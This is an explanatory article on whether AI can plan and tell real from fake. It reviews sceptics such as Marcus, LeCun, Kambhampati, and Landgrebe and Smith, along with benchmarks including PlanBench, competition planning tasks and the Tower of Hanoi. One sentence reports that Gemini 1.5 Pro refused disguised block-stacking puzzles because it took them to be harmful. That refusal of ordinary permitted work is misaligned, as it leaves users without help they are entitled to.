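# Can AI tell real from fake and plan ahead? The limits sceptics claim and how they have been tested

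## What the sceptics claim and what would count as evidence

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public began to make wide use of programs that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. Some researchers and philosophers argue that such programs lack two abilities that people use all day. One is planning, which means working out a series of steps that leads to a goal and allowing for what each step will change. The other is telling what is real from what a person, or the program itself, has made up.

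Sceptics disagree about how fundamental AI's limits are. Some describe faults in current products. Others think the method behind those products can't overcome these limits, and a few hold that no machine of any design could match people. A test result that refutes one of these claims may not refute another.

### The systems and the terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers adjust the numbers until the formula predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents as well as it can, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. To answer a question, the program predicts one piece of text, adds it to what is already there, and predicts the next. No step in this prediction checks the text against the world, and when the result is fluent but false, researchers call it a hallucination.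 Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) uses the term "plausibility engines" for chatbots because their makers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and finished tasks, none of which is the same as truth.

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. It is still unclear whether this working counts as reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) treats the science as far from settled, even though one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

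An agent is a model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and receives the result of each action before taking the next. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test and sets its limits on time or length.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A cook who wants dinner at eight has to foresee that she will need the oven and light it in advance. The horizon of a task is how far ahead it reaches, measured either in steps or in the time a skilled person would take. The two measures can differ. A puzzle may take a thousand moves that all follow one simple rule, while a shopkeeper's order is a single step whose effects arrive a month later.

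A fabricated input is an image, statement, document or setting that someone made to pass for something it is not. Four kinds matter here, and they need different defences.

- **Pictures and videos.** The question is whether a camera recorded the scene, and the evidence may lie in the image itself.
- **Statements.** A false sentence can look exactly like a true one, so only knowledge of the subject or an outside source will help.
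- **Forged authority.** An instruction may be perfectly sensible and still not come from the owner whose name is on it. What needs checking is the sender.
- **Surroundings.** Testers may dress up an artificial environment as a real company. A model may also treat a real network as a test.

In every case, AI can mistake fake for real or real for fake. A detector that labels everything fake will catch every fake, but it is useless because it also labels everything real as fake. Hallucination is a separate fault because the model itself produces the falsehood.

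### Three strengths of claim

"AI cannot plan" may mean that this year's systems fail at it, that any LLM must fail at it, or that any machine must. One new system can disprove the first claim. A sceptic who makes the second must identify something in how LLMs work that more data and bigger networks will not fix. The third requires something close to a proof, because it covers designs that nobody has thought of yet.

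Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of LLM products, complains that they are unreliable and do not follow instructions. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes him as saying in December 2025 that people tell LLMs not to hallucinate "and they hallucinate anyway". Marcus thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches people in every area, is possible by other means. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which tries to rebuild human logic explicitly instead of relying on training data alone. He doubts that LLMs will wipe out office work because, as The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) quotes him, there are "too many white-collar jobs where getting the right answer actually matters".

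Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, recounts that Marcus offered Elon Musk a $1 million bet, which Musk did not take. Marcus listed tasks he predicted AI would not be able to do by the end of 2025, including driving reliably in an unfamiliar place under odd conditions and babysitting in a strange house.

Marcus's record on specific errors is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* points out that he used to publish lists of mistakes by OpenAI's early GPT models, and that later versions soon got most of them right. Marcus granted that the newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but denied that the underlying fault, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone. He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, he wrote that the problems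 he had been pointing out remained.

In September 2026 his tone changed. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum thread, gleem quotes his first reaction to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". He also called it vindicating, because in some of its most impressive work the product builds and manipulates explicit symbolic models of the world, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade. His opinion of the products has improved, but he still holds that LLMs lack world models. That claim is getting hard to test. If failures count as evidence that LLMs lack world models, and successes as evidence that someone has supplied them, only a success by an LLM without such additions could count against him.

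Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, criticised LLMs in general. In Communications of the ACM in 2023, he called them "amazing idea generators" but saw nothing in their training or use to suggest that they can do "any type of principled reasoning". His group's 2024 paper, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, denies in its title that ordinary LLMs can plan but leaves the question open for large reasoning models. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) sets out to explain the new models' promise, "sources of power" and limitations.

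Kambhampati remains sceptical about the reasoning steps that models write out. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, says Kambhampati considers them "less than they are cracked up to be". Kambhampati was still discussing these steps in July 2026, in his talk *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* at a workshop on planning (Kambhampati, 2026). A verifier is a checker that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. On this evidence, he has shifted from asking whether these systems can plan at all to asking where their successes come from.

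Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, still doubts LLMs. He left Meta in November 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative. He argues that LLMs have no world model, an internal means of predicting what an action will do, and that their errors accumulate over long tasks. He told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that systems of the kind he is building can plan, whereas LLMs "absolutely cannot do that". New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) reproduces the passage.

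He makes a narrower claim in *AI for the Real World* (Gamble, undated), an interview by an investor in his company. There he says LLMs are "just never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need common sense and planning, but he exempts coding and mathematics, where he thinks the handling of symbols more or less is the reasoning. A model that designs and writes a large program over many hours therefore contradicts the January statement but not the narrower claim. Evidence against the narrower claim has to come from tests in ordinary life or the physical world.

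### The case against every machine

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the strongest claim. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, argue in steps:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's, and the only way to engineer that is software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
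2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

These sceptics say AGI is "impossible", meaning "not ever", for mathematical reasons, just as no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they say that even a machine with the general abilities of a crow is impossible.

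In the technical sense used here, a complex system takes in energy, changes its own parts and boundaries, and reacts chaotically to small differences. Smith counts every family, the New York Stock Exchange and the climate as complex, but not the solar system or a car. In Smith's view, the Chernobyl power station was not complex in normal operation but became complex with the power surge of 26 April 1986.

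The central formal concept in the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one participant's long-run average matches the average over all participants. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal odds. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a gambler who wins once and loses once has multiplied his money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. For a gambler who starts with 100 and plays two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four leave him poorer.

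The sceptics also argue that machine learning relies on new cases coming from the same distribution as the training cases. Because human life keeps changing that distribution, they say, a low error in training does not guarantee a low error afterwards.

That much is sound, but "no guarantee" does not mean "impossible". People, too, have only past experience to go on. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to such processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But here they are asserting the difference between brains and machines that their argument had to establish.

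In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher in Montreal, asks what it means to say that people cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. If coping means handling them as well as a full predictive model would allow, people do not cope either. If people count as coping when they rely on rough, often flawed models, then such models are good enough for a machine too.

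Simon sees a second gap in the argument's use of the word "emulate". It may be impossible to predict exactly where and when a particular hurricane will come ashore, yet meteorologists can build model hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Copying one person's brain would be like predicting that particular hurricane, but building an AGI only requires making a new intelligent system, which is more like modelling hurricanes in general. Simon admits that someone still has to show that this can be done.

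Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, adds that the book shows AGI to be impossible only in practice and only with current mathematics. He thinks it also sets the bar too high, since a self-driving car has to be about as safe as a human driver and does not need a mathematical proof of safety. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection. They reply that mathematics captures regularities, and that a mind's response to a novel situation is not a regularity. That leaves the dispute at step 3. The critics have shown that the book does not prove AGI impossible, but they have not shown that AGI is possible.

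Landgrebe and Smith have not changed their minds. Smith said in 2022 that only a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus would overcome the barriers, and that "We are not holding our breath" (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the*, 2022). According to the publisher, the core argument "remains the same" in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), and their paper of October 2026 restates it. In that paper they also make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail tests built from constantly renewed material that is held back from training, because the machines will not cope with sequences absent from their training.

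### What hangs on it

In April 2026, LeCun told an audience that hundreds of billions of dollars are staked on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, an expectation he called "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Marcus worries that the rush into LLMs leaves other approaches short of money.

The claims also affect how dangerous AI seems. A machine that cannot plan is unlikely to take over the world, and Landgrebe and Smith's advice is to "Relax." Simon weighs the case for relaxing but ends his review with the words "I am still afraid". In an interview quoted by New Savanna, LeCun says he has "never believed" that AI systems are "intrinsically dangerous". His view cannot rest on the planning claim alone, since he is trying to build machines that do plan. He also said in the April lecture that an agent which acts without being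 able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". An inability to plan ahead makes deliberate, far-sighted harm less likely but accidents more likely.

### What a test can show

When a model fails a test, the fault may lie in the model, the harness or the test itself. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, is an example of a flawed test. Landgrebe and Smith report that OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including checks that rejected working solutions. The audit also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference answers from memory, so the test was also rewarding recall.

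Harnesses can matter as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. A score like that reflects both the model and its harness, so crediting the model alone requires knowing what memory, tools and instructions the harness supplied.

Testers can also bar models from using tools. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave models the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small frame, and did not let them run code. This isolates the model, but few users will meet that restriction, because a working agent can write a search program to find the moves. Whether the agent has then planned, or has only used a program that plans, depends on which claim is being tested. A sceptic about bare LLMs can count the search program as outside help, but a sceptic about all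 machines cannot, because the program is also a machine's work. The same dispute arose over a well-known failure on long puzzles, which *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* reinterprets as an "agentic gap", meaning that the models lacked the means to act rather than the ability to reason.

Successes need to be interpreted as carefully as failures. One sound success refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task, provided that the answer was not in its training data, no outside program did the disputed part, and luck is an unlikely explanation. It does not show that the model can do the task reliably. Even twenty successes in twenty independent tries are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 14%. That rate may not matter to a mathematician who wants one proof and can check it, but it will matter to a firm that lets an agent pay its bills.

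On the other hand, no number of failures can establish that no machine could ever have an ability. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this, describing their claim as "modal and universal" and noting that a broken benchmark shows only that the benchmark cannot establish the ability. A model's failure to plan in 2023 is also evidence only about models of that time, unless the tester can identify a cause that later models share. The most informative tests therefore use problems whose answers a program can check step by step and whose wording a researcher can disguise, so that a memorised solution does not help. Stacking toy blocks is one such problem, and planning researchers had it long before LLMs existed.

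## Blocksworld and the planning competition

For decades, computer scientists have built programs that make plans, and since 1998 they have compared them at the International Planning Competition. One of its standard puzzles is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks on a table one at a time until they form a particular stack. The puzzle is easy for people but was hard for early LLMs.

### How a program checks a plan

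In planning research, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four blocks. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and blue and orange are on the table. Red and yellow are "clear", meaning nothing is on top of them, and the hand is empty. The goal is a single fact, that orange is on red.

An action is allowed when the current state, *s*, contains all the facts listed as its preconditions. Its effects are the facts it makes true (added) or false (deleted). The next state is (*s* − deleted facts) ∪ added facts, so all other facts stay the same. The shortest plan for the example has four actions.

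| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from orange | yellow on orange, yellow clear, hand empty | holding yellow, orange clear | yellow on orange, yellow clear, hand empty |
| 2. Put down yellow | holding yellow | yellow on table, yellow clear, hand empty | holding yellow |
| 3. Pick up orange | orange on table, orange clear, hand empty | holding orange | orange on table, orange clear, hand empty |
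| 4. Stack orange on red | holding orange, red clear | orange on red, orange clear, hand empty | holding orange, red clear |

After the fourth action the state contains "orange on red", so the plan is valid. VAL, the program that planning researchers use to check plans, works in this way. If the plan left out the second action, VAL would reject it at "pick up orange", because the hand would still be holding yellow.

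GPT-4 solved this problem in six actions. It also took the red block off the blue block and put it on the table, which the goal did not require. Its plan was valid but not the shortest, and most of the tests here accept any valid plan.

Finding a plan is harder than checking one. A problem with *n* true-or-false facts has up to 2ⁿ states, or about a million for twenty facts. A classical planner such as Fast Downward searches these states, using estimates of the distance to the goal to decide where to look next. Blocksworld can be solved without this search by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. This always works but often wastes moves.

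### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

*PlanBench* is a collection of test problems from Kambhampati's group. The group thought tests based on everyday tasks could not separate planning from recall, because an LLM has read so much about such tasks. Their software therefore generates random puzzles, puts them into plain English, translates the model's answer back into formal actions and checks the result. The main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. In a second domain, Logistics, the model must plan deliveries by truck within cities and by plane between them.

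Given one solved example, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems. The collection also tests simpler skills, such as working out the final state from a starting state and a list of actions. GPT-4 got this right 31.8% of the time. The task requires only the bookkeeping in the table above, with no search, so GPT-4 often failed even when it didn't have to choose any actions.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, put GPT-4's average success rate at about 12%. That average seems to include disguised versions of Blocksworld. The group's figures for plain-English problems in ordinary Blocksworld and Logistics alone average about 23%. Extra training helped GPT-3 only a little; after training on 1,000 solved problems, it got about 20% of the test set right. Human volunteers did much better on the same kind of puzzle.

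Obfuscation disguises a Blocksworld puzzle by replacing the names of its blocks, actions and facts while leaving its structure unchanged. A classical planner does not use the meanings of the names, so the change does not affect it. According to an early draft of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the disguised puzzle is called Mystery Blocksworld after Mystery, an older domain by Drew McDermott about vehicles that carry cargo on limited fuel. GPT-4's success rate fell from 34.3% on the original puzzles to 4.3% when the new names were misleading English words and to 2% when they were random strings.

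Kambhampati calls what the models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they produce something close to solutions in their training data without working out whether it fits the problem. In Communications of the ACM, he compared them to job candidates asked the old interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear it may have had to think, but a good answer today probably shows only that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

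The fall in GPT-4's score does not prove this on its own. People would also find it harder to stack blocks if every name were a random string, and misleading words cause other problems. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, refused to answer the disguised problems because it took them to be harmful. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* offers stronger evidence from a further experiment, in which GPT-4 was given the key for turning the disguised words back into ordinary block stacking and still solved only 10% of the problems. LLMs are good at translating between formats, so a model that could work out plans from the rules should have regained most of the lost score.

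Even in 2023, though, GPT-4 could sometimes find a general method from a domain's rules without meaningful names, but it couldn't do so reliably. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2023), researchers asked it to write a program that would solve every task in a domain. When they removed the meaningful names, its best programs still solved all the test tasks in two domains and 93% in a third, but in three other domains they went from solving every task to solving none.

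### Pairing a model with a checker

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that an LLM cannot plan by itself but is a good source of candidate plans. In their proposed LLM-Modulo design, the model suggests a plan and outside checkers test it. If the checkers find an error, they report it and the model tries again.

This loop returns a plan only after the checkers accept it, so the plan is correct as long as the checkers and the formal description of the problem are correct. But the loop may not find a plan, because the model has to propose a good one. An early version solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems and 70% in Logistics. At the time, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of problems in Blocksworld and a seventh in Logistics.

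The group insisted on an outside checker because GPT-4 was poor at judging its own work. In one experiment, they asked the model to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers, its results got worse, because it sometimes passed over a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

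Kambhampati and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that an LLM "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own", because it spends the same time on each piece of text however hard the question is. This is a good argument against a model that has to answer at once, but a much weaker one if the model can write pages of working first, since a harder problem can then take more time. The group anticipated this objection and replied that training a model on step-by-step solutions changes the task. Seven months later OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model.

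### The test of o1

Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview within a week of its release and published fuller results in Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. The model solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary LLM, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. No earlier model had reached 5% on the disguised problems in the group's latest round of tests, but o1-preview solved 52.8% of them when the disguise used misleading words and 37.3% when it used random strings. In Logistics, it solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

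The group, which had called earlier LLMs approximate retrievers, therefore wrote that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner".

o1-preview still struggled with larger puzzles. On 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. The amount of hidden reasoning levelled off on long problems, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had set a limit in the preview version, which may have lowered the scores.

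The model also often failed to recognise that a problem had no solution. The group added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems, and o1-preview identified 27 as unsolvable. For 54 it wrote a full plan that could not work, and for the other 19 it returned an empty answer. When the names were random strings, it also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost, and its plans are guaranteed to be correct. When Valmeekam and colleagues put o1 in a loop with an outside checker, its score rose further, and the combined system could guarantee correct plans, which o1 alone could not.

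### The 2026 competition tasks

The strongest evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot plan comes from a study by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, revised in 2026. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so no model could have seen the answers. Some of the tasks are far larger than those in *PlanBench*, whose main set has at most five blocks. The longest plans in the table come from LAMA, a classical planner in the comparison. These plans are not always the shortest possible, and they cover only the tasks that LAMA solved.

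| Domain | What the plan must do | Largest task | Longest LAMA plan, in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 477 blocks | 1,194 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 252 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with several robots | 899 tiles | 62 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by elevator | 470 passengers | 1,438 |
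| Rovers | Collect samples and send data with planetary rovers | 29 rovers | 1,194 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 78 boxes | 860 |
| Spanner | Gather spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 21 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 49 vehicles | 212 |

Each model received the formal rules of the domain, the task, and solved examples from two other domains. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan.

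Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini's 11-task lead over the planner is too small to show which is better, since the 95% margin of error on its score is about 17 tasks either way if the tasks are treated as a random sample. But sceptics who said in 2024 that LLMs cannot plan would hardly have predicted that one would compete closely with programs that specialists have been improving for decades.

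The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 fits the distinction that Kambhampati's group draws between ordinary LLMs and reasoning models. OpenAI released both in 2025, but only GPT-5 is a reasoning model. The group's claim about ordinary LLMs still looks roughly right on these tasks, since GPT-4.1 failed 94% of them. The group had left open whether reasoning models could plan, and they now can on problems of this kind.

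They still lose to the planners in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic, probably for different reasons. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. A planner can avoid such traps by searching. Miconic needs little foresight, because an elevator can serve its passengers one after another. With 470 passengers, the difficulty is more likely to be writing over a thousand actions without a mistake, which the Tower of Hanoi puzzle tests more directly. In Rovers the plan has to coordinate many vehicles over a similar number of steps.

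Gemini must have made up for these losses in other domains, and the table suggests where planners are weak. A floor of 899 tiles needs far more than 62 actions, so LAMA cannot have solved the largest Floortile tasks. It also cannot have served 284 children in 252 actions. The overall score therefore compares systems with different weaknesses, and the planner would still be the better choice for Sokoban.

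### Recall, cost and guarantees

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp also disguised the names in all 360 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. Compared with the earlier results, these scores show that the best models now depend much less on familiar names.

| Model | Test | Ordinary names | Disguised | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 34.3% | 2% | 6% |
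| o1-preview | Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% | 37.3% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 360 competition tasks | 57% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 competition tasks | 68% | 64% | 94% |

The first two rows use the random-string version of the disguise. The tests differ in size and prompt wording, so the last column is only a rough guide, but the differences in it are very large.

One objection is that a model recognised four of the eight domains despite the new names, and could then have drawn on what it had read about them. If it recognised a puzzle as Blocksworld, it could use the known method of putting every block on the table first. But it would have had to identify the puzzle from its rules alone and then apply the method to a task it had never seen, without breaking a rule over what could be hundreds of actions. GPT-4 could not do this with five blocks even when it had the key to the disguised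 names.

A disguised domain is a weaker test of planning from first principles if the model recognises it. The tasks were new, but they used domains whose rules have been public since at least 2023. OpenAI and Google do not publish their full training data, and they may also have trained their models on problems of this type, using a checker to reward valid plans. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had done something similar with o1, using large amounts of artificial data. A model trained this way would still be producing plans rather than copying them. Testing how far the skill extends would require new domains with rules unlike any in the literature.

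Cost remains a valid objection to using LLMs for planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set no limit of their own on how much the models could write. A frontier model runs on expensive data-centre chips, whereas a planner can run on an ordinary computer. A company that already has a formal description of its problem has little reason to pay for an LLM to solve it. The case for an LLM is stronger when the problem arrives in an email or conversation and nobody has written down the rules. But these tests supplied complete formal rules, so they do not measure how well the models would plan without them.

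The models also do not guarantee that their plans are valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 tasks, and a user without a checker could not have told which ones. Classical planners fail too, but a sound planner reports that it has found nothing or runs out of time, rather than returning a plan that breaks the rules. Kambhampati's group made this argument against o1 in 2024, and it still applies despite the newer scores. Those scores do make LLM-Modulo more attractive, because a model that is right two times in three produces far more plans that the checker can accept than GPT-4 did. Where plan length matters, VAL's approval is not enough, because in this test it did not mean that a plan was the shortest.

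### ACPBench Hard and the parts of planning

Low scores on another test seem to contradict all this. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) broke planning into eight smaller tasks and wrote open-ended questions about each, using 13 domains. One task is to list every action that is possible in a given state. Another is to name a fact that can never become true, such as a block standing on itself in Blocksworld. A third is to name a landmark, a fact that must hold at some point in every plan that works. In the four-block example, "orange clear" is a landmark because nobody can move orange while yellow is on top of it.

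Kokel and colleagues found that most scores were below 65% and concluded that even frontier models had "a long way to go". They revised the paper in February 2026, but the reasoning models whose scores they single out, o1-preview and o1-mini, both date from September 2024. They report that o1-preview scored 89% on predicting the effects of an action, 80% on choosing a good next action, and 66% or less on everything else. The scoring is also strict, so a model that lists eight of nine possible actions gets no credit for that question. These results therefore do not conflict with what Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 2026.

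Newer results on the same questions are harder to dismiss. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, which anyone can download. The largest had 27 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. The researchers analysed the models' scores with a statistical method from educational testing and found two separate abilities behind them.

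The models got better at following what single actions need and do as they grew larger and when they wrote out their working. Neither change did much to improve their ability to work out what is possible across the whole puzzle, which they need to identify landmarks and facts that can never become true. When the models had to name an action that could never become possible, they were right about 3% of the time. When they only had to judge a suggested answer as true or false, they were right about 60% of the time, but guessing would have been right close to half the time.

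Huang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the errors and found that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters could use a list of what was reachable but was bad at making one. On questions about facts that can never become true, the model scored 56.9% unaided and 70% when given the full list. When asked to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because its code described the puzzle wrongly. Across all the questions, its final answer was right whenever its program produced a correct list.

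A weakness of this kind need not stop a model from writing valid plans. Anyone who knows the Blocksworld recipe can rebuild any stack without working out which states are unreachable. The weakness would matter more in Sokoban, where the player has to see when a box is about to get stuck for good. Sokoban is one of the domains where frontier models still lose, but the link between the weakness and those losses is only a guess. Huang and colleagues did not test proprietary models such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and they accept that larger models might have abilities that the ones they tested lacked. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the *ACPBench Hard* questions would be a direct test.

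## The Tower of Hanoi and the argument that errors compound

A plan of a thousand actions fails if one of them breaks the rules, even when the planner has a correct method for solving the puzzle. LeCun based a general argument against LLMs on this fact. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each part of an answer from the parts before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the basis for everything after it.

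### The formula and its two assumptions

If every step has the same probability *e* of going wrong, the probability that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 steps without an error. For 1,000 steps the chance is 0.004%, or about one in 23,000. Training can make *e* smaller, but as long as *e* stays above zero, a long enough output will almost surely contain an error.

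*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which LeCun prepared for a debate at New York University in March 2023. The paper points out that the argument assumes that the risk of an error at each step doesn't depend on what happened at earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the whole output.

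LeCun was open about the first assumption. His seminar slides included the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun also called this a strong assumption when he spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. Fridman asked whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth after a mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems behave as the formula requires, especially when a checker guides them.

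The formula's prediction depends heavily on errors being independent, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model understands a task nine times out of ten and then makes no errors. The tenth time, it misunderstands the task and gets 10% of the steps wrong. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, and 1,000 steps just as often. Dependence can also make success fall faster than the formula predicts, for example if the error rate climbs as the output gets longer.

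If errors are independent but the model can repair them, its chance of being on track levels off instead of falling exponentially towards zero. If it goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and when off track recovers with probability *r* at the next, then in the long run it is off track a fraction *e* / (*e* + *r*) of the time. With *e* = 1% and *r* = 50%, that is about 2%, so the model has about a 98% chance of being on track after a hundred steps or a million.

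Much ordinary work leaves room to correct mistakes. A programmer can fix a bug an hour after writing it, and one badly chosen word rarely spoils an essay. LeCun's formula fits best when a single mistake ruins the whole result, which is why researchers turned to the Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle.

### The puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move all the smaller disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

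The table gives the chance of a perfect solution under LeCun's formula at three levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

### Apple's test

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as proof of LeCun's and Marcus's doubts. They tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line must swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of block stacking.

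The team compared reasoning models with ordinary LLMs built on the same base, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text an LLM reads and writes. None of the models had tools. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move, accepting any legal solution, even one with unnecessary moves.

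On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary LLMs did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero once the puzzles became large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and none at nine. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, the model began to write less working, although it usually had room to write much more.

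The collapse was steeper than the compounding formula predicts. In his essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus reads Apple's charts as showing that Claude solved slightly under 80% of seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. An eight-disk solution consists of two seven-disk transfers and one extra move, so at a constant error rate, Claude's success should have fallen only to about 60%, roughly the square of its seven-disk score. A constant rate also cannot explain how the position of the first mistake varied. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

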